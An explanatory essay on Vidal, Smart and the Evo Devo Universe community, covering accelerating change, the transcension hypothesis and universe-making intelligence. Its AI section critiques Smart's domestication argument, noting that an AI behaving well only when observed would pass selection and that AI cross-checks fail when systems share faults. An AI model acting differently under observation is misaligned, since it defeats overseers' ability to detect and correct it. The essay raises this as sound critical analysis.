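# Clément Vidal, John Smart and the Evo Devo Universe community

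## The people, the two founding ideas and how the community works

Clément Vidal is a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), and John Smart is an American futurist who studies the pace of technological change. In 2008 they founded Evo Devo Universe, a network of scholars who ask whether the universe as a whole evolves and develops somewhat as living things do. The name comes from "evo-devo", biologists' shorthand for evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species shape each other.

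The founders brought different ideas to the project. Vidal belonged to a Brussels circle that works on the global brain, the distributed intelligence its members see emerging as people, software and machines become more closely connected. Smart had spent most of a decade working on accelerating change, the claim that major gains in complexity, from life to technology, have come at ever shorter intervals. In their later work, the two men extend these ideas to extraterrestrial civilizations and to the origin and end of the universe.

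### The global brain and its Brussels home

Vidal took his doctorate under Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist who studies how machines, organisms and societies steer themselves. Heylighen thinks the world consists of interactions rather than things. His university home page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes a system as just a network of processes that has become stable and keeps producing itself. On this view, networks can be intelligent as well as individuals. People who act, explore and learn leave traces that others respond to, much as ants follow scent trails, and the group may solve problems that no member could solve alone. Heylighen believes that humanity is now going through a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems come together under a new level of organization, as single cells once did in the first animals. The global brain is the intelligence at that new level.

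In 1996, according to the website web3.lu, Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed the first algorithms for making the web collectively intelligent. In *Francis Heylighen*, a profile of his colleague, Goertzel explains the principle as a statistical one, in which bad opinions cancel out and good ones reinforce each other when everybody's opinions are pooled. That works only if people make their mistakes independently. When they copy one another or share a bias, pooling strengthens the mistake, and a more tightly connected network gives them more chances to copy. So closer connection doesn't by itself make the network more intelligent, and much depends on how it combines its members' opinions.

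Valentin Turchin founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, an international attempt to write an evolutionary philosophy collaboratively, and Heylighen has been one of its editors since 1990, according to his author profile, Socionauki's *heylighen f*. By 2018 Heylighen described the project as essentially dormant after Turchin's death. The Center Leo Apostel (CLEA) at the VUB dates from 1995. Apostel, a Belgian philosopher, wanted to join the specialized disciplines in one coherent worldview, according to CLEA's *Latest events*. Heylighen became CLEA's research director in 2024, when it merged with the university's centre for logic and philosophy of science. He has also long directed the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO).

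Work on the global brain began with the Global Brain Group, a discussion forum that Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel started in 1996. The group held the first international conference on the subject in 2001. The Global Brain Institute followed in January 2012, inside CLEA, with money from the Yuri Milner Foundation. According to web3.lu, its task was to find a mathematical theory of how information spreads through the network in a brainlike way. CLEA still calls the idea its "guiding metaphor" in *global brain and the future information society*, which seems a fair description. It files this work under one of its standing worldview questions, "where are we going to?", which Vidal later asked about the cosmos.

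Vidal had arrived in Brussels with master's degrees from Paris in philosophy, logic and cognitive science. CLEA's profile of him, *Clément Vidal*, gives 2013 as the year of his doctorate. In *The Beginning and the End*, the thesis that became his book on intelligence and the fate of the universe, Vidal (2013) thanks Heylighen for an "intellectual rebirth" and admits to having felt almost angry at learning such simple and powerful concepts so late. He says he owes Smart his passion for astrobiology and his general view of the universe as something that both evolves and develops. He and Smart also identified the Barrow scale, which ranks civilizations by how small a structure they can manipulate. Vidal's interest in the subject went back to high school, when he read the physicist Paul Davies and began to wonder whether mind might have something to do with the birth of new universes.

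CLEA lists two aims for Vidal's current research, which are to understand and help along the emergence of the global brain and to look for advanced life in certain double stars. In October 2026 he gave a CLEA seminar on what he calls the planetary cooperation barrier, a deadlock that keeps the Earth's geological, biological, cultural and institutional systems from joining into one cooperative whole. CLEA's summary suggests that overcoming this barrier involves limits on sovereignty, changed incentives and enforceable rules. This is a more guarded view than saying the transition is already under way, since people would have to design a large part of it.

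### Accelerating change

Smart co-founded a tutoring company, Hyperlearning, and later studied physiology and medicine in San Diego, under the systems theorist James Grier Miller, and futures studies in Houston, according to AbeBooks' *John Smart*. In 1999 he started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's *John Smart* describes as the first website devoted to a multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. The "singularity" in the name is the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. Smart was also an affiliate of ECCO, Heylighen's group, according to World Transformed.

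Smart's nonprofit, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, set out the basic argument for its 2004 conference. Exponential growth normally stops when resources run out, but *What is Accelerating Change?* holds that a few special systems escape this limit because they keep doing more with less. Computer chips are the main example. If their capacity doubles every 18 months, as Moore's law has it, it doubles ten times in 15 years, a roughly thousandfold gain. Engineers get around obstacles along the way. In the mid-1990s, the industry expected trouble around 2005 with depositing metal on silicon, and in 2001 a team at the University of Massachusetts found a way to do it with a supercritical fluid.

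The foundation presents Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar alongside Moore's law, as the same pattern on the largest scale. Sagan, an astronomer, compressed the history of the universe into a single year. In the version Vidal gives in *The Beginning and the End*, one second stands for 475 years, and the first humans appear at about 10:30 p.m. on 31 December. Five thousand years of written history would take up the last ten or eleven seconds.

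These are very different kinds of evidence. Anyone can count transistors, but somebody chose the events on the calendar, and people know more about the recent past, so they have more recent events to choose from. Evo Devo Universe concedes on its main page that such choices can be arbitrary, but replies that dozens of scholars, using a wide range of models, have found acceleration in life, culture and technology on Earth.

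The same page also contains what looks like the most awkward fact for a universal law of acceleration, which is that the early universe slowed down. Quarks bound together within microseconds, atomic nuclei formed within minutes, and the universe became transparent after about 300,000 years. The first stars took around 100 million years and the first galaxies a billion. Speeding up came only later, and Evo Devo Universe calls the pattern "quite robust" only from the Ediacaran animals onward, some 575 million years ago. That is about the last four percent of cosmic history, on one planet. (By another measure, the energy flowing through particular objects, the group thinks some local systems have been accelerating since the first galaxies.)

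People also disagree about whether technological change is accelerating now. According to Wikipedia's *Accelerating change*, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner have each argued that technological innovation has stopped speeding up and is now declining. Evo Devo Universe, by contrast, says the mass use of deep-learning AI since 2023 has made acceleration more noticeable than ever. Both could be partly right, since one technology can advance rapidly while invention slows across the rest.

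### The Stanford conferences

The Acceleration Studies Foundation began in 2003 as the Institute for Accelerating Change and held a conference at Stanford University in each of its first three years (Acceleration Studies Foundation, *Accelerating Change*).

| Dates | Theme | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 September 2003 | The future of accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, Eric Drexler, Tim O'Reilly, Howard Bloom |
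| 5–7 November 2004 | Physical space, virtual space and interface | David Brin, Brad Templeton |
| 16–18 September 2005 | Artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification | Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge, Peter Norvig, Esther Dyson |

Before the first meeting, Smart said in a press release carried by Nanotechnology Now that "accelerating change is a fact". The organizers still opened the claim to debate. Emerson (2003) announced in *Technological Acceleration* that Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, would debate his "law of accelerating returns" with the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi. The speakers listed in KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003) also included Howard Bloom, who wrote a book titled *Global Brain*, so accelerating change and the global brain were both represented at the conference five years before Evo Devo Universe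 existed.

By 2005 the emphasis had moved to machines. Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity" in this sense, spoke on whether humanity could avoid a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superhuman AI. Smart's own talk offered "a developmental perspective on accelerating change", according to the speaker list in Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005 kicks off in 10 days* (2005). He later applied this idea to the cosmos, reasoning that if acceleration is part of a developmental process, one that repeats a predictable sequence as an embryo does, it should happen on other planets too. The conferences stopped after 2005. Other groups had begun to hold singularity meetings, and the Acceleration Studies Foundation says it turned back to research in 2008. It is now a subsidiary of the Evo-Devo Institute, the nonprofit that sponsors Evo Devo Universe.

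### How Evo Devo Universe works

Vidal and Smart got in touch in 2007. In *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, Vidal (2009) recalls that most scholars who studied the cosmos were theoretical physicists, and that their approach did not connect with life, intelligence or technology. The project began in January 2008, according to web3.lu's *Evo Devo Universe*. By July a *Call for Papers* (2008) was inviting physicists, biologists, philosophers and others to "explore and critique" the idea of a universe that resembles an organism. The Complex Systems Institute in Paris paid for a conference, and 35 scholars met at the École Normale Supérieure on 8 and 9 October.

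Vidal then ran a peer review that produced about 40 referee reports. He accepted one paper without review, an essay by the mathematician Louis Crane that had circulated since 1994 and that other researchers already cited. The volume contained 12 papers, and Vidal invited anyone to comment on them in print. Rob Hengeveld, an ecologist, told a fellow contributor that definitions of life are unnecessary and can do harm. The physicist Jan Greben objected to Vidal's own paper, saying that his model of the universe did not need fine-tuned initial conditions. This open commentary may be the most useful thing the network has done, because readers get the objections and replies side by side, which is rare in edited volumes.

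The physicist Georgi Georgiev soon joined as the third co-director, and two biologists, Claudio Flores Martinez and Michael Price, came later. Day-to-day discussion takes place on a moderated mailing list, EDU-Talk. To join, a scholar must have published at least one substantial article on complexity or a related subject. A web publication without peer review counts if the moderators think it good enough. Evo Devo Universe reserves at least half of the places for people with a university or institutional affiliation. Discussion follows the Chatham House Rule, so members may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it without permission. The rule is meant to let scholars try out odd ideas without risking their reputations. But outsiders can't check the discussions, and an unattributed argument is weak evidence of what the experts think.

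The list had roughly 120 members in 2026. Georgiev, Smart and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution, Development and Complexity*, had already mentioned more than 100 publishing scholars, so the network has probably not grown much since. Not all its plans have been carried out. web3.lu mentions a second conference planned for 2013 on the American East Coast, but the foundation's list of past meetings does not include it. From 2017 the group instead held one-day satellite meetings at the Conference on Complex Systems, a large annual gathering. It held two in Cancún that year, and later ones in Thessaloniki (2018), online (2020), and in Salvador, Brazil (2023), Exeter (2024) and Siena (2025). Every meeting since 2018 has had the title "Physics of Self-Organization", a more conventional subject for physicists than a universe that reproduces.

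One of the Cancún meetings led to the 2019 volume, which Springer published with 19 papers by 37 authors. The papers cover subjects as varied as cosmology, religion and the use of special operations forces as a kind of global immune system. Georgiev and colleagues call the idea of the universe as a replicating, intelligent system "the most speculative" part of their program.

### What endorsement meant, and what a network can do

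Vidal's thesis lists many scientists who "endorsed the project", including Heylighen, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, the cosmologist George Ellis, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the historian David Christian. They backed a project to study certain questions, and nothing in *The Beginning and the End* suggests that they accepted any particular answer. The list also includes Greben, who had criticized Vidal in print. Most members of the Evo Devo Universe community hold the evo-devo view, but the community describes it as "neither exclusive or proven". Its main page also presents some well-known scientists as "exemplars" of evo-devo thinking, with a disclaimer that most of them have no affiliation with the group and may not agree with it.

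The network can put a cosmologist in touch with an embryologist, find the weak step in an argument and get the objection published, which is useful for a question that belongs to no single discipline. It has no laboratory, so it can't make the measurements that would decide between hypotheses, and it can misjudge which ideas are promising. Vidal gave the prize for the best paper of 2008 to Laurent Nottale, a physicist who extends Einstein's relativity to changes of scale. Vidal reports, among other results from Nottale's work, a forecast that the Arctic ice would melt completely in 2014 or 2015, corrected from an earlier date of 2011. More than four million square kilometres of sea ice survived in both summers. One failed forecast doesn't refute the whole theory, but refereeing could not have shown that the forecast was wrong.

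The community needs people with telescopes and data to test its ideas. Vidal has tried to interest them with the High Energy Astrobiology Prize, which he presents on his website as an invitation to research, criticize or fund tests for advanced extraterrestrials.

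## Smart's argument from accelerating change to a developing universe

Smart starts from the history of one planet and ends with a claim about every advanced civilization. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Complexity on Earth has grown at an accelerating rate, and the energy flowing through the most complex systems has grown with it.
2. These systems keep accelerating because they need less space, time, energy and matter for each computation.
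3. The acceleration is a developmental process, so it happens on other Earthlike planets too.
4. It ends only when intelligence becomes about as dense as a black hole, and by then the civilization has left the observable universe.

### Measuring complexity by energy

Anyone who says that complexity is accelerating needs a way to measure complexity. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses power density, the energy that flows through a system each second per unit of its mass. He gives it in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram. Evo Devo Universe lists his approximate values, converted here to watts per kilogram.

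| System | Power density (W/kg) |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.00005 |
| Stars such as the Sun | 0.0002 |
| Planets | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Animals, including the human body | 2 |
| Brains | 10 |
| Modern society | 50 |

The Sun gives off far more energy than a person, but it is so heavy that each kilogram gives off almost none. A 65-kilogram person uses about 130 watts, or two watts per kilogram, which is 10,000 times the Sun's figure. The systems in the table appeared in roughly this order, so Chaisson takes the rising numbers as a record of growing complexity.

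Some systems have very high power densities without being complex in the way a brain is. Evo Devo Universe itself mentions explosions and jet engines. A candle that weighs 50 grams and gives off 75 watts would have a power density of 1,500 watts per kilogram, thirty times that of modern society. The community replies that the measure is imperfect but still correlates with complexity in the major transitions. That seems reasonable, but it means somebody has to decide beforehand which systems count as complex.

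The figure for society also depends on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides the power that people use, roughly 19 trillion watts, by the mass of their bodies. This leaves out the buildings and machines that most of the energy flows through. In *Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass*, Emily Elhacham and colleagues (2020) estimated the mass of these at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead gives less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, which puts society below plants.

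Other researchers list milestones and measure the gaps between them. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, used thirteen such lists in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. On these assumptions, a shorter gap always means a bigger jump in complexity. The acceleration therefore comes from the spacing of the milestones, which depends on what scientists thought worth listing.

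Modis then fitted the data to an exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper, and an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks almost the same at first but later levels off. He preferred the logistic curve, on which complexity was already growing at its maximum rate and its growth would slow. That curve also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, though lists of milestones are weak evidence for such a claim. Evo Devo Universe acknowledges that these lists can be arbitrary and wants researchers to test many definitions of complexity. Even a robust record of past acceleration couldn't show whether the acceleration will continue.

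### More computation from less

Smart attributes the acceleration to what he calls STEM compression, in which leading systems use less space, time, energy and matter for each computation. His Acceleration Studies Foundation describes this as a move inward. Important processes become smaller and more local, which the foundation calls densification, and information and simulation take the place of physical action, which it calls dematerialization. For example, an engineer who tests a bridge on a computer doesn't have to build a trial bridge.

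The best evidence comes from computing, where engineers have so far replaced each kind of hardware that reached its limits, such as vacuum tubes, with a denser one. But more efficient computation doesn't have to make a civilization smaller. People have responded to it by computing far more, and their total energy use has kept growing. Chaisson's numbers require something like this, because if each computation takes less energy, power density can rise only when the number of computations grows faster than the energy each one uses falls. STEM compression is therefore decent evidence that intelligence gets denser, but there is very little in it to suggest that intelligence stops spreading outward.

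### Twins, development and the 95/5 rule

Identical twins have the same genes. Both will grow a heart, lose their milk teeth and go through puberty at about the same age, but their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains will differ. Evo Devo Universe calls the processes behind the shared sequence developmental and those behind the differences evolutionary. (Most biologists use "evolution" for the change of populations over generations, so they wouldn't describe the differences between twins this way.)

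The community applies the same distinction to universes. Two universes with identical physical constants would both produce galaxies, stars and rocky planets, though the details would differ. Smart thinks both would also produce life, intelligence and accelerating technology.

He expects the predictable part to be small. In *KCSS* (short for "Keep Calm and See the Solutions"), an essay on AI, Smart (2026) sets out his "95/5 rule", under which about 95 percent of what one sees in a healthy complex system will look random, unpredictable and locally controlled, and about 5 percent will look predictable and controlled from the top. Evo Devo Universe connects the rule with the work of the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who found that a small set of core processes, including the genetic code, has barely changed, while evolution has reworked the much larger body of regulatory DNA around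 them.

The rule is a useful reminder that even a developing universe would be mostly unpredictable. But its ratio is hard to test, because genomes, brains and economies have no common unit to count. The rule also gives no way to identify which 5 percent of the Earth's history would happen again elsewhere.

Embryologists know that growth is developmental because they have watched many embryos go through the same stages. Astronomers can make similar comparisons among stars because they see huge numbers of them at every age. In his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart compares two stars of the same type to identical twins. We know of only one technological civilization, so the community relies instead on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms, as animals on different continents have done.

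The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould drew the opposite lesson from the fossil record. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he argued that if the history of life ran again from the early animals, it would take a different course and probably wouldn't produce humans. Eyes have evolved many times, so convergence is good evidence that they would evolve again, but it's much weaker evidence for radio telescopes, which only one species has built.

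The early universe slowed down in producing complexity, which is awkward for an argument from accelerating change. Evo Devo Universe compares this to early embryos, which also slow down in producing complexity. But if development can involve both slowing down and speeding up, neither pattern is much of a test for it.

### Black holes and the Barrow scale

In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated where compression must stop. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy (E = mc²), the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

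Squeezing that kilogram into a black hole doesn't raise the number, but it shortens the distance signals have to travel, so all parts of the computer can work on one problem together. It also shrinks the memory from about 10³¹ bits, in a one-litre computer, to about 10¹⁶. A black hole would therefore suit problems that need fast communication and little memory, which is a narrower advantage than Smart's argument requires.

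Smart's inward trend fits the Barrow scale, which goes back to the cosmologist John Barrow and ranks civilizations by the smallest objects they can manipulate. The better-known scale of the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranks them by their energy use, from that of a planet to that of a star and then a galaxy. On Barrow's scale, a civilization starts with objects about the size of its members and moves on to genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei (about 10⁻¹⁵ metres), elementary particles and finally the structure of space and time (about 10⁻³⁵ metres). Humans edit genes, build molecules and can move single atoms, so they are somewhere in the middle.

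Vidal uses both scales together, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) introduces them side by side. A civilization could advance on either scale or on both. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal gives his own reasons for thinking that black holes attract intelligence, several of them practical. Fusing hydrogen turns about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release from 6 to about 40 percent, depending on how fast the hole rotates. Vidal also considers black holes as computers and as a possible means of making new universes.

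These are reasons to want a black hole, and a civilization could use one for power while sending ships elsewhere. Vidal's claim is therefore easier to accept than Smart's. Astronomers could also look for evidence of it, because matter falling into a dense object shines.

### The transcension hypothesis

Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, recalls that he first presented the transcension hypothesis to an academic audience at a 2010 Royal Society meeting, where Vidal also spoke. In the 2012 version, Smart proposes that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe" by turning to smaller and denser scales until they live in something like a black hole.

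Smart hopes civilizations would meet at black holes. Clocks run more slowly near a black hole than far away, so a civilization close to one could experience only a short interval while billions of years passed outside. Black holes might merge in that time, and their inhabitants could compare what they had learned. However, the expansion of the universe is carrying distant groups of galaxies apart faster than gravity can bring them together, so a civilization could at best meet others from its own group.

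The hypothesis offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found extraterrestrials in a galaxy with so many old stars. It also makes predictions:

- A civilization's radio, radar and television leakage lasts only briefly, and then reliably stops.
- Deliberate messages are rare. Smart argues that a one-way message would make the civilizations that receive it more alike, which would leave them less to learn from each other, so advanced civilizations would consider it unethical to send one.
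- Planets with signs of life are scarcer in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, because more of the civilizations there have already left.

Silence alone is weak support for Smart's hypothesis, because we would also expect it if intelligent life were rare or short-lived, or if the distances were too great. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* notes that the hypothesis assumes life has emerged at a constant average rate. If life became common only recently, the silence needs less explanation. Vidal and colleagues say that people have barely searched, so the lack of evidence doesn't yet show much.

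The other predictions are better tests, though their results would be hard to interpret. A signal could stop because a civilization had transcended, died out or switched to cables. A shortage of planets with life in the inner galaxy might be due to exploding stars, which are more common there.

The word "invariably" makes the hypothesis demanding, because a single civilization that kept expanding could have spread across the galaxy by now. Vidal and colleagues point out that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, long enough for 4,500 crossings. Smart expects civilizations that stay in ordinary space to be "developmental failures", and therefore very rare.

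Even if civilizations very rarely fail to transcend, some may still have failed. If one civilization in a thousand failed, and the galaxy had produced a thousand civilizations, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Smart's argument requires either very few civilizations or a developmental process far more reliable than those known from biology.

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, questions whether intelligence must pass through technology at all. A mind that already had immortality, perfect memory and unlimited processing capacity would have no use for technology. Vinn suggests that beings close to this could be scientifically ahead of any technological society. The example conveniently assumes a mind with these abilities, and it's hard to see how one would arise without tools. Still, the example shows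 that Smart has generalized from a species that makes tools.

### Does development protect acceleration?

An asteroid, a plague or a war could end acceleration at any stage. Evo Devo Universe describes the growth of complexity on Earth as "improbably and curiously smooth" despite many catastrophes, and suggests that networks protect this growth. It gives the example of the human embryo. By its figures, spontaneous abortions fall from 40 percent in the first week of pregnancy to 0.1 percent in week 42, as more complex networks form and stabilize the fetus. It also suggests that a catastrophe can strengthen a network that is large and diverse enough.

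Alex, a reader who commented on Smart's 2021 essay, suggested a simpler explanation for the embryos, that genetic defects kill the weak ones early. Suppose that 40 of every 100 embryos have a fatal defect and all 40 die in the first week. Losses then fall almost to zero in the second week, although no embryo has become more stable. Smart agreed that early development weeds out some defects, but replied that older embryos also tolerate more errors and that their maturing networks regulate them better. He wasn't sure which of these two effects mattered more, but his intuition was that the networks did.

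Doctors can investigate this because they can count the embryos that die, but nobody can count the planets where intelligence failed to appear. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". Observers exist only on planets whose history allowed them to evolve, so they tend to underestimate any danger that would have kept them from evolving.

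The effect can be large. Suppose a disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets with complex life, and only five of those 50 still produce observers, while the other 50 planets all do. Of the 55 planets with observers, only five, or 9 percent, were struck, compared with half of the original 100. Scientists on these planets could easily conclude that something was protecting them.

This seems to me the most serious problem for the protection claim.

 

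Survivors would find a smooth history whether or not anything had protected them. But the anthropic shadow hides only disasters that would have ruled out observers, so life's repeated recoveries from smaller ones still count as evidence of resilience. Evo Devo Universe itself raises another possibility, that the universe has so many planets that some survive by luck, and leaves the question open.

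Smart is more confident. Alex pointed out that western Europe took over a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart answered that a particular set of organizations had fallen, and that it was "not much of a fall" for the wider network. If a collapse that large counts only against the organizations involved, it's hard to say what would count against the network.

### What the community says about AI

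Smart sees AI as the next stage of the same process. In *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, a January 2026 interview for The Trajectory, he describes artificial general intelligence as a "meta-system transition" comparable to the emergence of cells or brains. Heylighen uses the same term for the step that would produce a global brain. In *KCSS*, Smart adds that older networks persist when a new one forms, as cells did when brains evolved. He concludes that AI should be "a source of comfort, not fear".

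His main reason is selection. He argues that people are domesticating their machines, much as they domesticated animals, by retiring AI systems that are unreliable or hostile. AI systems also increasingly check one another for bias and deception, which Smart compares to an immune system. But breeders select for behaviour they can see, and an AI system that behaved well only under observation would survive that kind of selection. Checks by other AI systems help only if those systems don't share the same faults.

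Smart also expects power to spread out. He divides AI into top-down systems run by companies and governments, and personal ones controlled by individuals. Millions of personal AIs would resist a top-down system that overreached, while the large systems would help to catch personal ones that turned malicious. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that decentralized computing for AI is growing twentyfold a year and centralized computing fivefold, with local AI ahead in capability by 2031. Five years of twentyfold growth would multiply decentralized computing by 3.2 million, so the forecast depends heavily on whether that rate can last. In the meantime, he advises people never to let a single AI make a critical decision, and to stop and think when two of them disagree.

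Smart has a more technical proposal, which he calls natural alignment. Danaylov (2022) reports in *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis* that Smart and the computer scientist Nakul Gupta were writing a seven-part series on it. They hold that safe and wise AI will require engineers to imitate both the brain and the way genes guide an organism's development. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists five issues. Imitating development is the more unusual half of the proposal, but development alone doesn't make an organism friendly to others, since parasites also develop reliably.

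Evo Devo Universe calls the study of acceleration "accelerationology" and distinguishes it from accelerationism, which it describes as "blind faith in plutocratic libertarian capitalism and disruptive change". Its members want to understand acceleration so that people can regulate it, and many worry about the new threats it creates. They have good reason to insist on the difference, since anyone who believed that acceleration was inevitable and self-protecting would see little point in slowing it down. Smart rejects that conclusion at least for climate change, where he thinks it would be "reckless" to assume that the necessary changes will happen without human effort.

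## The Beginning and the End: intelligence as a maker of universes

Smart proposed that technology would become more compact until it reached the density of a black hole. Vidal came to a similar idea by asking why the constants of physics allow anything complex to exist. In *The Beginning and the End* he proposes that intelligent beings could one day make new universes, and that earlier ones may have made ours. His defence depends on his method for comparing answers to very large questions, which takes up the first third of the book.

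### Comparing worldviews

Vidal thinks the main task of philosophy is to build worldviews. A worldview, for him, is a connected set of answers to questions he takes from Leo Apostel: what exists, where it all comes from, where it is going, what is good and evil, and how people should act. Experiments can't settle all of these, so he compares worldviews by nine criteria. A good worldview should be consistent, agree with science and cover a wide range of questions. It should also fit what the person who holds it already knows, help them live and move them emotionally. For a group, it should reduce conflict, encourage socially useful behaviour and tell its message in stories. Vidal doesn't say how much each criterion should count, so a scientist and a theologian could use the same list and still disagree.

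Much of this comes from Heylighen's circle. Heylighen had already drawn the worldview questions as parts of a control system, in which an agent perceives its surroundings, predicts what will happen, compares this with its goals and acts. Vidal reproduces the diagram and applies it even to a bacterium, which senses chemicals and moves towards food. He based his nine criteria partly on a list by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher and partly on work by Heylighen and Klaas Chielens in memetics, the study of why some ideas spread better than others. But emotional force and a good story help an idea spread whether or not it is true, so a worldview could score well on several of the criteria and still be false.

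Vidal also sorts speculations into three kinds. He calls a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to expect that observations will support or refute it, philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge to answer a philosophical problem, and fictional if it goes further than that. A claim can move from one kind to another. When Giordano Bruno wrote in the sixteenth century that other stars had planets, nobody knew whether telescopes could ever find them, but astronomers now find them routinely. Vidal classes the making of universes by intelligent beings as a philosophical speculation.

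### Why fine-tuning is only a conjecture

Many physicists have calculated that a small change in one constant would leave a universe without stars, or without carbon. Vidal accepts that our universe is this sensitive but denies that this proves fine-tuning, because a change in a second constant might compensate for the first. Such confusions are common in the subject, and he apologizes for having written about fine-tuning in papers such as *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics* (2010) when his real subject was why physical theories contain numbers that they can't predict.

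Changing one constant at a time explores very few of the possible universes. With two constants that can each take three values, there are nine possible universes, and this method reaches five. Vidal counts 31 free constants in physics and cosmology. If each could take three values, there would be about 618 trillion possible universes, and this method would reach 63.

Physicists who changed several constants together have found other promising universes. Victor Stenger simulated 100 universes with random values for four constants, and stars lived long enough to make heavy elements in most of them. Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez removed one of the four fundamental forces, the weak nuclear force, and adjusted other constants to compensate. Their "weakless universe" still had galaxies, long-lived stars and elements up to iron. The cosmologist Luke Barnes reviewed the field in 2012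 and concluded that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Vidal thinks that Barnes may well be right, but that nobody has explored enough possible universes to know.

This seems a sensible position, though Vidal's standard of proof is oddly strict. By his logical definition, a universe is fine-tuned for life only if, after one constant is changed, no adjustment of the others could make life possible again. Suppose that only one universe in a trillion allowed life, and that the constants differed slightly among those few. Most people would call that fine-tuning, but it would not meet his definition. Elsewhere he asks the better question of how rare complex universes are among all possible universes.

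### The Cosmic Evolution Equation

To make that question manageable, Vidal adapts the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could communicate with. The cosmologist George Ellis and two colleagues had already extended it to a whole universe, and Vidal calls their version the Cosmic Evolution Equation:

N(life) = N(g) × N(s) × f(s) × f(p) × n(e) × f(l) × f(i)

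Here N(life) is the number of planets with intelligent life, N(g) the number of galaxies and N(s) the average number of stars in each. A fraction f(s) of stars are suitable for life, a fraction f(p) of those have planets, and each such star has an average of n(e) habitable planets. Life begins on a fraction f(l) of habitable planets, and intelligence follows on a fraction f(i) of those.

As an example with invented numbers, a universe with 100 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each has 10²² stars. If a tenth are suitable, half of those have planets, and the stars with planets average 0.2 habitable ones each, there are 10²⁰ habitable planets. If life begins on one in a thousand of them and intelligence follows on one in a million of those, 100 billion planets have intelligent life. But if these last two fractions are instead one in 10¹² and one in 10¹⁰, the expected number is 0.01, and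 about 99 in 100 such universes would have no intelligent life. Astronomers can estimate the earlier terms, but nobody knows the last two.

Vidal proposes to estimate them by simulation, in a field he calls artificial cosmogenesis, the subject of his paper *Artificial Cosmogenesis* (2012). Researchers would first simulate our universe many times, with the same constants but different chance events, to see how reliably intelligence appears. Then they would change the constants. If intelligence appeared in 900 of 1,000 re-runs of our universe but in only 3 of 1,000 universes with other constants, our universe would seem to produce intelligence reliably and to be unusual in doing so.

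Such results would still leave considerable room for sceptics who say that probabilities make no sense for universes, although Vidal expects them to leave none. Somebody has to decide beforehand which universes are possible and how much weight to give each, and no simulation can settle that choice. Suppose that life needs some constant to lie between 1 and 2. If every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the chance of life is 10 percent, but if the range runs to 1,000, the chance falls to 0.1 percent.

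Cosmologists have simulated the growth of galaxies in great detail, but simulating the origin of life from the laws of physics is still a long way off. Vidal also admits that other universes might have no galaxies or planets, and so would need a different equation.

### From natural to artificial selection

If our universe turns out to be unusual, something should explain why. In 1992 the physicist Lee Smolin suggested cosmological natural selection, an explanation modelled on Darwin's theory. Smolin assumed that each black hole produces a new universe, whose constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes with more black holes would then have more offspring, and after many generations most universes would have constants suited to making black holes. Making many black holes takes massive stars, so a universe with many black holes would also have much of what life needs.

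Astronomers can test Smolin's theory. If our universe is typical, most small changes to its constants should reduce the number of black holes. Tony Rothman and Ellis replied in 1993 that some changes might increase the number or make no difference. Smolin also predicted an upper limit on the mass of neutron stars, because a low limit lets more dying stars collapse into black holes. He first put the limit at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. In 2010 Paul Demorest and colleagues reported a neutron star of 1.97 solar masses, and Smolin raised his limit to about two. In 2022 Roger Romani and colleagues estimated the mass of another at 2.35 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Vidal worried about revising predictions in this way to save the theory. Smolin's defenders could also say that our universe hasn't reached the optimum yet.

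Vidal also has deeper objections to Smolin's theory. Animals compete for food and space, but Smolin's universes share no environment to compete in. Smolin assumes that offspring universes resemble their parents without giving a mechanism of heredity. And if life depends on very precise constants, random changes to them would usually make it impossible. Vidal proposes that intelligent beings could solve these problems. They would test possible universes in simulations, choose the most promising constants and pass them on to a new universe.

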